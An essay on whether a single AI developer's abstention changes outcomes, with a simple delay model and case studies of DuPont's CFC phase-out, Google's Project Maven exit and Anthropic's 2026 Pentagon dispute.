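# If one company abstains, will another build it anyway? Whether a single AI developer's participation changes the outcome

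## The argument that someone else will build it, and what it assumes

The few companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability are called frontier labs. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their leaders have warned for years that the technology could do catastrophic harm. In 2023, according to an explainer on NDTV's website, the chief executives of all three agreed that the risk of extinction from AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. They have kept building it, and one of the main reasons they give is that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because a competitor would carry on with the same work.

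The replacement claim, the general form of that reason, is that if one company abstains, others will do what it would have done about as soon and about as well. Abstention means any choice not to build, sell or release something the company could, from closing down altogether to holding back one finished product. If the claim is true, a company's decision to take part determines who leads and who profits, but the technology arrives either way. Much of the companies' public case for carrying on depends on the claim being true.

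The claim concerns a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the company had chosen otherwise. Nobody can observe how the last decade would have gone without OpenAI, but companies in several industries have withdrawn, refused or waited, and there are records of what their competitors did next.

### How the companies put it

In May 2015, some months before OpenAI existed, its future chief executive Sam Altman made this argument in an email to Elon Musk. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. In that case, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes the email, which came out in a later court case. Altman treats the arrival of AI as settled and concludes that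 the only open question is who develops it first.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stated the argument plainly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He thinks the recipe is simple, because powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he thinks authoritarian states would keep going, and he sees no way to persuade them otherwise. On his account, stopping would therefore prevent the technology only if the whole world stopped. At most, he thinks democracies could slow the pace slightly by denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies, gaining a lead of a few years, and using some of that lead to build more carefully.

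Anthropic has also written the argument into its responsible scaling policy, the published rules that tie its further AI development to safety measures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were advancing rapidly (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise*, 2026). The July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues in more detail that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer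 would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The passage is therefore a forecast and offers no evidence from a lab that paused.

The argument combines two conflicting claims. One is that a company's exit would change nothing, and the other is that a careful company's exit would make things worse. A company that believes the second claim thinks its participation matters, so it cannot also say that it makes no difference. The NDTV explainer describes how labs combine the two in practice. They think someone will build the technology anyway, and because each lab distrusts its rivals' judgement, each prefers to build it first as the responsible one.

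### Critics who accept the premise

Some of the companies' harshest opponents agree that a single lab is replaceable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. They write in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the book's website, that if OpenAI closed, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese developer DeepSeek or some other company or nation would "destroy the world in its stead".

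Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to individuals. If Altman tried to shut OpenAI down tomorrow, they argue, the company and its investor Microsoft would resist, and might well replace him with someone who preferred to keep the money flowing. His attempt might make things worse. In their view, a plan that fails if Altman or the head of Google refuses is "no plan at all". They conclude that only a globally coordinated halt would work, imposed by governments with advice from people who understand chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign compliance.

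Both camps accept that someone else will build it, but their agreement doesn't prove the premise. Amodei supports it with a remark about how simple the recipe is, and Yudkowsky and Soares support it with a list of capable competitors. Neither is evidence about what those competitors would do, or when. The premise is also convenient for both camps, because it spares a company from having to stop alone and lets campaigners for a treaty direct all their effort at governments.

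The two camps disagree about whether a worldwide halt is achievable. Amodei thinks it isn't, and in November 2026 he was still calling a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable. They also disagree about whether it matters who builds the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be equally fatal whoever built it, so replacing one builder with another wouldn't change the outcome. Amodei thinks the outcome depends mostly on how careful the builder is.

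In *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, Luise Freese (2026) argues that societies regulate industries because a firm that behaves responsibly is at a disadvantage when its competitors don't have to. On this view, "somebody else will do it" is a good argument for rules that bind every firm, and no argument against them.

Others reject the starting point. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that people in the debate treat a speculation about future AI as a given and let it constrain every policy choice, when it ought to be one outcome among others that a society may promote or avoid. That is a fair objection to Altman's 2015 email, but it weakens the replacement claim less, because that claim is only about whether a single firm can prevent a technology. Yudkowsky and Soares hold,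 without contradiction, that humanity as a whole can decline a technology but a single firm cannot prevent it.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument that abstaining makes no difference has five premises.

1. **Ability.** Other actors have the knowledge, equipment and skill to do what the company would have done, or can soon get them.
2. **Willingness.** At least one of those actors would choose to do it.
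3. **Timing.** They would do it about as soon.
4. **Conduct.** They would do it no worse: they would build, test and sell it with at least as much care.
5. **Influence.** The company's abstention would not change what anyone else does, whether rivals, customers, employees or governments.

The conclusion that the company is irrelevant needs all five. Suppose rivals are able but unwilling: then nobody builds the thing. If they are willing but two years behind, the world gains two years. If they are prompt but careless, abstaining does harm, which is Anthropic's stated fear. And if others respond to the abstention, the effect could run in either direction, since a rival may copy the restraint or may hurry to take the empty place in the market. (Strictly, the replacement must do the thing no better, either. A company whose replacement would behave better has a reason to leave, and companies do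 not usually advance that argument about themselves.)

This argument is about consequences, and whether they make taking part permissible is a separate moral question. Someone can be certain that another company would build the technology and still think it wrong to build it themselves.

Anthropic does not hold the irrelevance argument. It relies on the listed assumptions about ability, willingness and timing, and rejects the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explains that the company was founded to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He denies that a replacement would behave as well as Anthropic. He also denies that other companies ignore what Anthropic does, and his "race to the top" strategy depends on their paying attention, since it means competing in ways that push rivals to adopt safer practices. When a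 recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, and it gives no figures, but it is a clear enough statement of what Anthropic believes.

Amodei writes in the same essay that the race to the top works best for the company in front, but he concedes that being in front "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's presence at the front speeds everyone up, its absence would slow everyone down by some amount. Even the claim about timing, "nearly as fast", has to allow for that slowdown, and he does not say how large it would be.

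Anthropic's policy also covers cases in which the company would not expect a quick or careless replacement. In an appendix on competitors, it makes two commitments about models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow, it commits to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it loses its significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can already make that case, Anthropic commits to delay until it can do the same. In effect, the company treats the premises about timing and conduct as questions of fact whose answers can change from year to year. It reserves the right to pause in other cases but does not commit to doing so.

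### Timing, conduct and rules

Asking only whether AI will arrive leaves out much of what people care about. A technology's trajectory consists of when it arrives, how safely people build and use it, and what rules apply. Two worlds might get the same AI system in the same month but differ in safety and rules. For example, the developer might test whether the system can help make biological weapons, and block requests for such help, in only one of them. Only one might have a law requiring every developer to run that test.

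Rules belong separately on the list because companies do not set them alone and because they change what every later company finds worth doing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of letting the industry police itself, centres his reply to Amodei on this point. He writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. A company can influence the rules by abstaining, through norm-setting, which means adopting a practice that rivals or lawmakers then copy. Even if a refusal does not change when a technology arrives, it might show a legislature that the industry can operate under a restriction.

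The usual evidence for the replacement claim is diffusion, the spread of the knowledge, equipment and skill to build a technology to many actors, and in AI that evidence is substantial. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay on competition law, count only three or four companies at the front: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. But a larger group behind them, including Meta, DeepSeek and the makers of the Chinese model family Qwen, regularly releases models that would have led the world six months earlier, and trains them for a fraction of the leaders' cost. Goldstein and Salib expect this to last because capability grows with computing power by a power law. Each further step of improvement therefore costs a multiple of the one before, and a developer that stops one step short avoids most of the cost. Better algorithms also keep lowering the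 cost of reaching any given level of capability.

Smaller developers also intend to keep building, judging by their objections to a proposed slowdown. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) describes their protests after several heads of frontier labs called for one in September 2026. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He objected that a freeze would hand the market to whoever was strongest when it began. Nick Frosst, a founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar complaint.

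Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter commentary from the same month, judged that two American companies dominated progress at the frontier and that the rest would struggle to catch them. This is compatible with many developers being able to match last spring's best model, because very few can build the more capable models that come next. How easily others could replace an abstaining company therefore depends on which kind of model it declines to build.

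Diffusion directly affects whether other developers are able to build the system, and also whether they are willing, because a cheaper project attracts more developers. It has less bearing on the other premises than it seems to. A six-month gap behind a leader that is still advancing doesn't show how fast the follower would progress without a leader. The number of capable developers also doesn't determine how careful each one is, or whether they and their governments would react if one company stepped back.

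Some developers also continue only because the others do, so one lab's choice can affect whether others are willing to build. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary safety pause in coordination with rival labs. That would be a conditional pause, which begins only if rivals join or ends if they do not. In a unilateral pause, one company stops some or all capability work without waiting for others. If several labs would each stop on condition that the rest did, each would certainly replace any lab that stopped alone, but none would do so if all stopped together. Counting willing competitors does not distinguish this situation from one in which every lab would continue regardless. Altman has also qualified the appeal to competition. Business Today's *'No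 amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* reported that he warned against letting competitive pressure push capabilities ahead of the industry's ability to understand and monitor them, and said that companies should not wait for legislation before strengthening their safeguards.

### An illustration: one lab leaves

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the timing premise depends on things the slogan leaves out. Suppose *n* equal labs each have the same small chance λ per month of reaching some milestone, independently of the others. The chances add up, so the field as a whole reaches the milestone at a rate of *n*λ per month, and the expected wait is 1/(*n*λ) months.

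With five labs and an expected wait of 24 months, λ is 1/120. If one lab closes and everything it had is lost, the expected wait rises to 120/4, or 30 months. With twenty labs and the same initial wait, λ is 1/480, and losing one lab raises the wait to 480/19, or about 25.3 months. So far this is the familiar point that one lab matters less when there are many.

In the five-lab case, another lab would have come first anyway four times in five, so the departure has no effect on the date. One time in five, the departing lab would have come first, and the world then waits another 30 months on average for one of the remaining four. The average delay of six months is a fifth of that wait. A company in this position can truthfully say that its exit would probably change nothing, even though the expected delay is half a year.

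When a real lab withdraws, at least some of its staff, chips, money and customers move to its rivals, which is called reallocation. If a share *r* of the departing lab's resources moves and is as productive there as before, the field's rate becomes (*n* − 1 + *r*)λ. With five labs and 80% reallocation, the expected wait is 120/4.8, or 25 months, so the withdrawal causes a delay of one month rather than six.

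| Equal labs at the start (expected wait 24 months) | Wait after one leaves, nothing reallocated | Wait after one leaves, 80% reallocated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 months | 26.7 months |
| 5 | 30 months | 25 months |
| 20 | 25.3 months | 24.2 months |

Reallocation affects the delay as much as the number of competitors does. The delay is almost the same with five labs when most resources change hands as with twenty when none do. Even with two labs, which is close to Alberto's description of the frontier, heavy reallocation cuts the delay from 24 months to less than three.

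The length of the delay therefore depends on how a company abstains. A company that shuts down, as in the case Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, frees its engineers to take other jobs and its chips for other companies to rent. A company that pauses but keeps its researchers and computers, and puts them to work on safety, loses customers and some of its investors' patience but little else. Shutting down would cause a delay near the bottom of the possible range, while pausing would cause one nearer the top, at least for as long as the company can pay its bills. Companies that say stopping would be pointless seldom specify which kind they mean.

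The model is crude, and its simplifications could lead it to understate or overstate the delay from one lab abstaining. It treats labs as equal, but losing the strongest would cause a longer delay than losing the weakest. It also treats their chances as independent, but followers use what the leader has already shown, released or leaked, so λ may fall for everyone if the leader drops out. However, a rival that sees an opening may raise more money and speed up. The calculation covers only the date of first arrival and leaves out any effect on labs' conduct or on rules.

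In a process like this one, the standard deviation of the wait is as large as its average, so a single history could never show whether one lab's exit had delayed the field by six months or not at all. The effect is easier to judge when a company turned down a specific contract or held back a specific product, because the date of the replacement is known.

### Four questions for any case

The premises turn into questions that one can ask of a company that actually withdrew, refused, waited or joined in.

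To count as a replacement, another developer must have done the same thing as the company that left. A weaker model or a partial substitute for a cancelled contract is at most a partial replacement. A competitor that was already selling the product before the company left may only have picked up its customers.

The delay before another company delivers the system starts on the day the abstaining company could have delivered it, which may be earlier or later than the day that company announced its decision. A delay of weeks supports the companies' argument, while one of years defeats it for most purposes. The importance of a six-month delay depends on what people could do with the time.

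Judging the replacement's behavior means comparing it with what the absent company would have done. The company's own description of its standards is weak evidence of that, and its conduct in similar business that it kept is better evidence.

To judge whether a company's refusal changed what others did, one can look for rivals that copied its restraint, rivals that sped up to exploit it, and customers, employees and governments that acted differently afterwards. Cause is hard to establish, because a law passed after the refusal may have had nothing to do with it. The law is stronger evidence if lawmakers cited the refusal, or if rivals who had fought the rule dropped their opposition once one of them had shown that it could do without the business.

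## DuPont and the end of CFC production

For much of the twentieth century, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used to cool refrigerators and car air conditioners, propel aerosol sprays, expand plastic foam and clean electronic circuits. They were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and because the patents had expired in the 1940s, chemical companies in many countries made them. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, for years opposed any limits that applied to the United States alone, but in 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs.

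CFCs are so stable that they neither break down nor wash out of the lower atmosphere. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine, which sets off a chain of reactions that destroys ozone. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. A pound of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a cut in one country achieves nothing if a factory elsewhere makes up the difference.

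### From the first warning to the reversal

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont called the theory unproven and asked for two or three years of research before any regulation. It also promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone.

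In 1975 one of DuPont's customers, the household-products company Johnson Wax, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The American government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but European governments refused to follow, and European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban.

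DuPont acknowledged in 1986 that world production fell after the aerosol restrictions and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, so the American producers' loss of share does not prove that others simply replace whoever abstains. They lost share largely because American demand shrank while demand elsewhere held up. When world output recovered, the growth came from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam. One large country and a few smaller ones had held production down for about a decade.

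DuPont was still determined not to face another American rule that its foreign competitors could ignore. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to set up an industry lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which argued that any further controls should be international (Smith, 1998, *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*). Soon afterwards, new studies lowered the predicted loss of ozone, the Reagan administration lost interest in regulating, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

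In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumptions. In September 1986 DuPont supported a United Nations agreement to limit emissions worldwide, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It added that substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years if governments provided the incentive. A year later, countries meeting in Montreal agreed to halve production and consumption of the five main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998.

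On 22 February 1988 three senators challenged DuPont to honour its promise of the 1970s. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not yet "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, he now promised "an orderly transition to the total phase-out", without giving a date, and said that DuPont was urging other producers to join it.

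### What DuPont could have done by leaving

Smith puts DuPont's share of the CFC market in 1985 at 27% worldwide and half of the American market. The world made 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs that year. If DuPont had closed every plant and no rival had increased production, world output would have fallen by roughly 600 million pounds. That is far less than the immediate 85% cut that EPA officials said in 1986 was needed to stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere.

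Rivals would surely have replaced some of DuPont's lost output, because the industry had spare capacity and nobody needed DuPont's permission to use the process. But they might not have replaced all of it quickly, because CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price and companies made them near their customers. DuPont supplied half of the American market, so the remaining American producers would have had to double their output to replace it without costly imports.

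The effect of DuPont's exit depended heavily on how much of its output rivals replaced. DuPont's scientists expected demand to grow by several percent a year. By a rough calculation that assumes 3% growth, world output would have stayed below its old level for between ten and eleven years if rivals had replaced none of DuPont's output. If they had replaced 80% of it, growth would have made up the rest in under two years.

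DuPont had more influence over what its customers did. Refrigerator makers and electronics companies were choosing equipment that would run for years, and they would not build around a chemical whose main supplier was giving it up. DuPont's managers knew that the 1988 announcement would push customers to switch quickly, as Maxwell and Briscoe note. Some switched faster than DuPont wanted. Electronics firms had called the solvent CFC-113 irreplaceable, but they moved to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, and never bought the substitute DuPont had hoped to sell them. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992 (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). Even if a rival had replaced all of DuPont's CFC-113 production, it would have found fewer buyers.

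### How the treaty dealt with replacement

DuPont's support mattered to the negotiations because governments depended on industry to tell them what was technically possible. Falkner points out that governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes. DuPont was the largest producer, so when it said that alternatives were five years away, other producers could no longer easily call limits impossible. The industry's united opposition ended when DuPont changed sides. European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough and wanted a treaty so that it could sell the results. They were slow to accept an agreement, and France's Atochem opposed it until the talks ended.

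DuPont also wanted protection from the producers it was asking to take part. Its support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that European companies would gain no competitive advantage. The negotiators capped both production and consumption so that no region would gain an advantage, and defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports.

That left countries that stayed out. A factory in such a country could have taken over the output that members gave up, and the treaty's trade rules closed off most of its market. The OECD sets them out:

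- From January 1990, members could not import the main CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them.
- Members later had to ban imports from non-members of listed goods containing CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners.
- The treaty discouraged members from exporting the technology for making CFCs to non-members.

The outsider could then sell only to other outsiders, a market that shrank each time a country joined. Developing countries had further reasons to join, since the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified. The OECD thinks it is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed, because they were combined with the fund and the extra time.

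Trade sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them, so a threat to use them is often empty. Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that this threat was believable, mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty and undo their own cuts. He calls this "trade leakage", which is the replacement problem at the level of countries. This fear discouraged countries from cutting alone, but it also gave members a reason of their own to enforce the bans. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and Barrett reports that the hint worked.

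### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont has always attributed its decision to end CFC production to the science. In 2007 it told Congress that the NASA panel's report had led it to act "voluntarily and unilaterally" in 1988, more than two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out. Another DuPont official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect in the week of the decision.

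Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made the real decision in 1986, largely for financial reasons. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, only a few large companies had the skill to make them, and customers would barely notice the price, since the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But nobody would pay the higher price while cheap CFCs remained on sale, so it would take government regulation to create the new market. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and expected an international limit to be milder. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, described chemicals as a business "where you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

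The commercial explanation fits 1986 better than it fits the nine days in March 1988, when the new evidence clearly determined the timing. Falkner observes that DuPont could still have defended the 50% cut as a reasonable compromise, as most of its customers continued to do. He thinks it expected tighter rules and wanted to help design them. DuPont may also have feared lawsuits, since its promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful would have made continued production hard to defend in court, but neither Falkner nor Maxwell and Briscoe offer evidence for this motive.

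A related dispute is whether the substitutes existed before the treaty. If they did, DuPont gave up very little. The blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011) reproduces an exchange on this between Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, and the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. Parson maintains that the threat of regulation prompted the advances that proved the alternatives workable, and that these advances all came after governments had decided on cuts. Pielke replies that DuPont identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

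Both can be right, because a company can patent a process long before it has a product that is safe to put in a kitchen. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that in 1988 HFC-134a still faced years of toxicity tests, and that another promising DuPont compound, a replacement solvent for electronics, had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals.

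The best quantitative evidence supports Parson. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) compares the number of patents and scientific articles mentioning 14 candidate substitutes with the number mentioning other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The counts for the substitutes were flat until 1987. Dugoua estimates that the treaty then raised patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%, or by 135% and 180% using a second method that builds a closer comparison group. Patents rose gradually after the signing rather than in a burst, which does not fit well with the theory that companies had been hiding finished inventions. Her method cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of DuPont's own decision in 1986 to restart its research.

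### Did anyone take DuPont's place?

DuPont's exit from CFCs does not show whether, or how quickly, rivals would replace a company that withdrew alone. DuPont announced an end to production but kept making CFCs into the mid-1990s, under limits that also bound its main rivals. It had planned to stop in 1994, but the American government, under pressure from car makers, asked it to continue for another year. Smith regards this as a broken promise. The closest thing to a real withdrawal was the American aerosol ban, after which rivals kept their own customers but for years did not fill the gap.

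DuPont's rivals behaved at least as well as DuPont once the treaty bound them all. The German company Hoechst planned to stop producing CFCs in 1995 and did so in 1994, before any other chemical company. Before the treaty, the rivals had behaved worse than DuPont, at least in Europe, where they kept supplying CFCs for spray cans after American companies had shown how to make the cans without them.

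The case for DuPont's influence is strong, though other causes were at work. Falkner credits its 1988 announcement with splitting the industry and shifting the debate from reduction to elimination. Hoechst endorsed a phase-out that December. The European Community and President George H. W. Bush followed within a day of each other in early 1989, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000. But Hoechst was also responding to a German parliamentary commission that wanted a 95% cut, and the US Congress already had tougher bills before it. A manager at the British producer ICI played down DuPont's announcement, saying it had long been clear that these CFCs would disappear. DuPont's head of external affairs had argued for going first because he expected a competitor to do so if DuPont didn't. DuPont probably made CFC production end sooner, but it is much less likely that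 production would have continued indefinitely without the company's decision.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People used CFCs to keep food cold and clean circuit boards, and a different chemical or process could do the same jobs. The general ability that makes an advanced AI model valuable is often also what makes it dangerous, so a company that gives up the model has no obvious substitute to sell. DuPont could expect to profit from the end of CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. A company whose whole business is AI would give up far more. AI companies have asked for regulation too, but few could expect a ban on their main product to open up a better market.

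CFCs were also easier to monitor than AI. A few large companies made most of them, the industry already had a reliable system for reporting production, and customs officers could inspect a cylinder or a refrigerator. Even so, smuggling became a serious problem. The OECD reports that the treaty's members also dropped a plan to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, because detection would have been impossible in some cases and too expensive in others. Most of what people make with AI likewise doesn't contain the AI, so a trade rule would have to concentrate on chips and data centres, which are easier to find than copies of a model or its output.

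The evidence of harm also differs. By 1988 scientists had measured ozone loss and linked it to chlorine, while the worst harms that AI companies warn of are still forecasts. Finally, ozone loss depends on the total chlorine released, so every pound of CFCs that no company made reduced the damage, even if rivals kept producing. If the danger in AI comes from the first system to cross some threshold, cutting the number of developers from five to four may delay that system but would not reduce its danger by a fifth.

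## Military AI contracts refused by Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

DuPont kept making CFCs until a treaty bound its competitors as well, so nobody found out who would have taken its place. A refused government contract is a clearer test of whether another company will step in, because the customer still wants the work. In 2018 Google gave up a contract with the US Defense Department, and in 2026 Anthropic turned down new contract terms from the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

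### Google leaves Project Maven

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's first task was to train software to find and label people, vehicles and buildings in the footage, so analysts would know where to look. Google joined as a subcontractor, supplying machine-learning software and engineers. It said the software only flagged images for a person to review. Many of its employees thought finding objects in drone footage was too close to choosing what to bomb.

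News of the contract came out in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and Pichai published principles for the company's use of AI. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, quotes Google's commitments not to "design or deploy AI" in weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

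Maven continued after Google left, since Google had never been its only supplier and worked until its contract ran out, which gave the department months to arrange a successor. According to press reports, the data-analysis company Palantir had taken over by the end of 2019. Maven then grew from a tool for labelling video into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence on one map and helps officers select targets. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract for Maven worth up to $480 million, and in 2025 the department raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

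That record makes the refusal look futile, at least as a way of stopping Maven. Google was among the world leaders in image recognition in 2018, so its replacements may have done worse work for a while, but nobody has published a comparison. Other large suppliers did not follow Google's example. Microsoft and Amazon both said publicly that autumn that they would keep working with the military.

The best argument that Google's refusal mattered is that it influenced rules on military AI. Google's principles covered far more than one contract, and in October 2018 they contributed to its decision not to bid for a $10 billion military cloud-computing contract. In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted its own ethical principles for AI. The 2018 Maven protest had shown the department that engineers might refuse to work for it, but the protest was only one of several pressures, and the department's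 principles didn't rule out any type of weapon.

### Google's return

On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new principles that left out the bans on weapons and surveillance. Turner recalls that Hassabis nevertheless told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, had both signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control.

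In April 2026 Google agreed to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks. It signed hours after more than 600 employees publicly asked Pichai to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner had spent months trying to prevent the deal or improve it. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. Turner also wanted Dean to threaten to resign, and guesses from the terms Google accepted that Dean did not. Turner left on 9 June. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several other employees have said publicly that they resigned over the deal.

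Turner concludes that a "seat at the table" is worth little, because employees with ethical objections won no binding provision in the clearest test they were likely to face. He is a participant in the dispute and did not see the negotiations, but the published terms support him on the lack of a binding provision. Internal objections had some effect in another case. Tom's Hardware reports that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

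Google's policy of refusal lasted about seven years, though in practice the company kept refusing until about the eighth. By then, it was helping to replace Anthropic, which had also refused.

### What Anthropic refused

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, is the best record of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contests. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A version for national security work, called Claude Gov, had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and could help with foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The contract always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude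 and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's general AI platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. Better models could resolve the objection about weapons, but not the one about surveillance.

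Anthropic did not ask to end its contract, but Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the replacement claim directly to Amodei, telling him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

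On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that already relied on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Negotiations still continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, emailed Amodei a new draft with the comment "I think we are very close here".

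### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the law challenged there covers the risk of sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not an adversary. Her order blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and contractors, but leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

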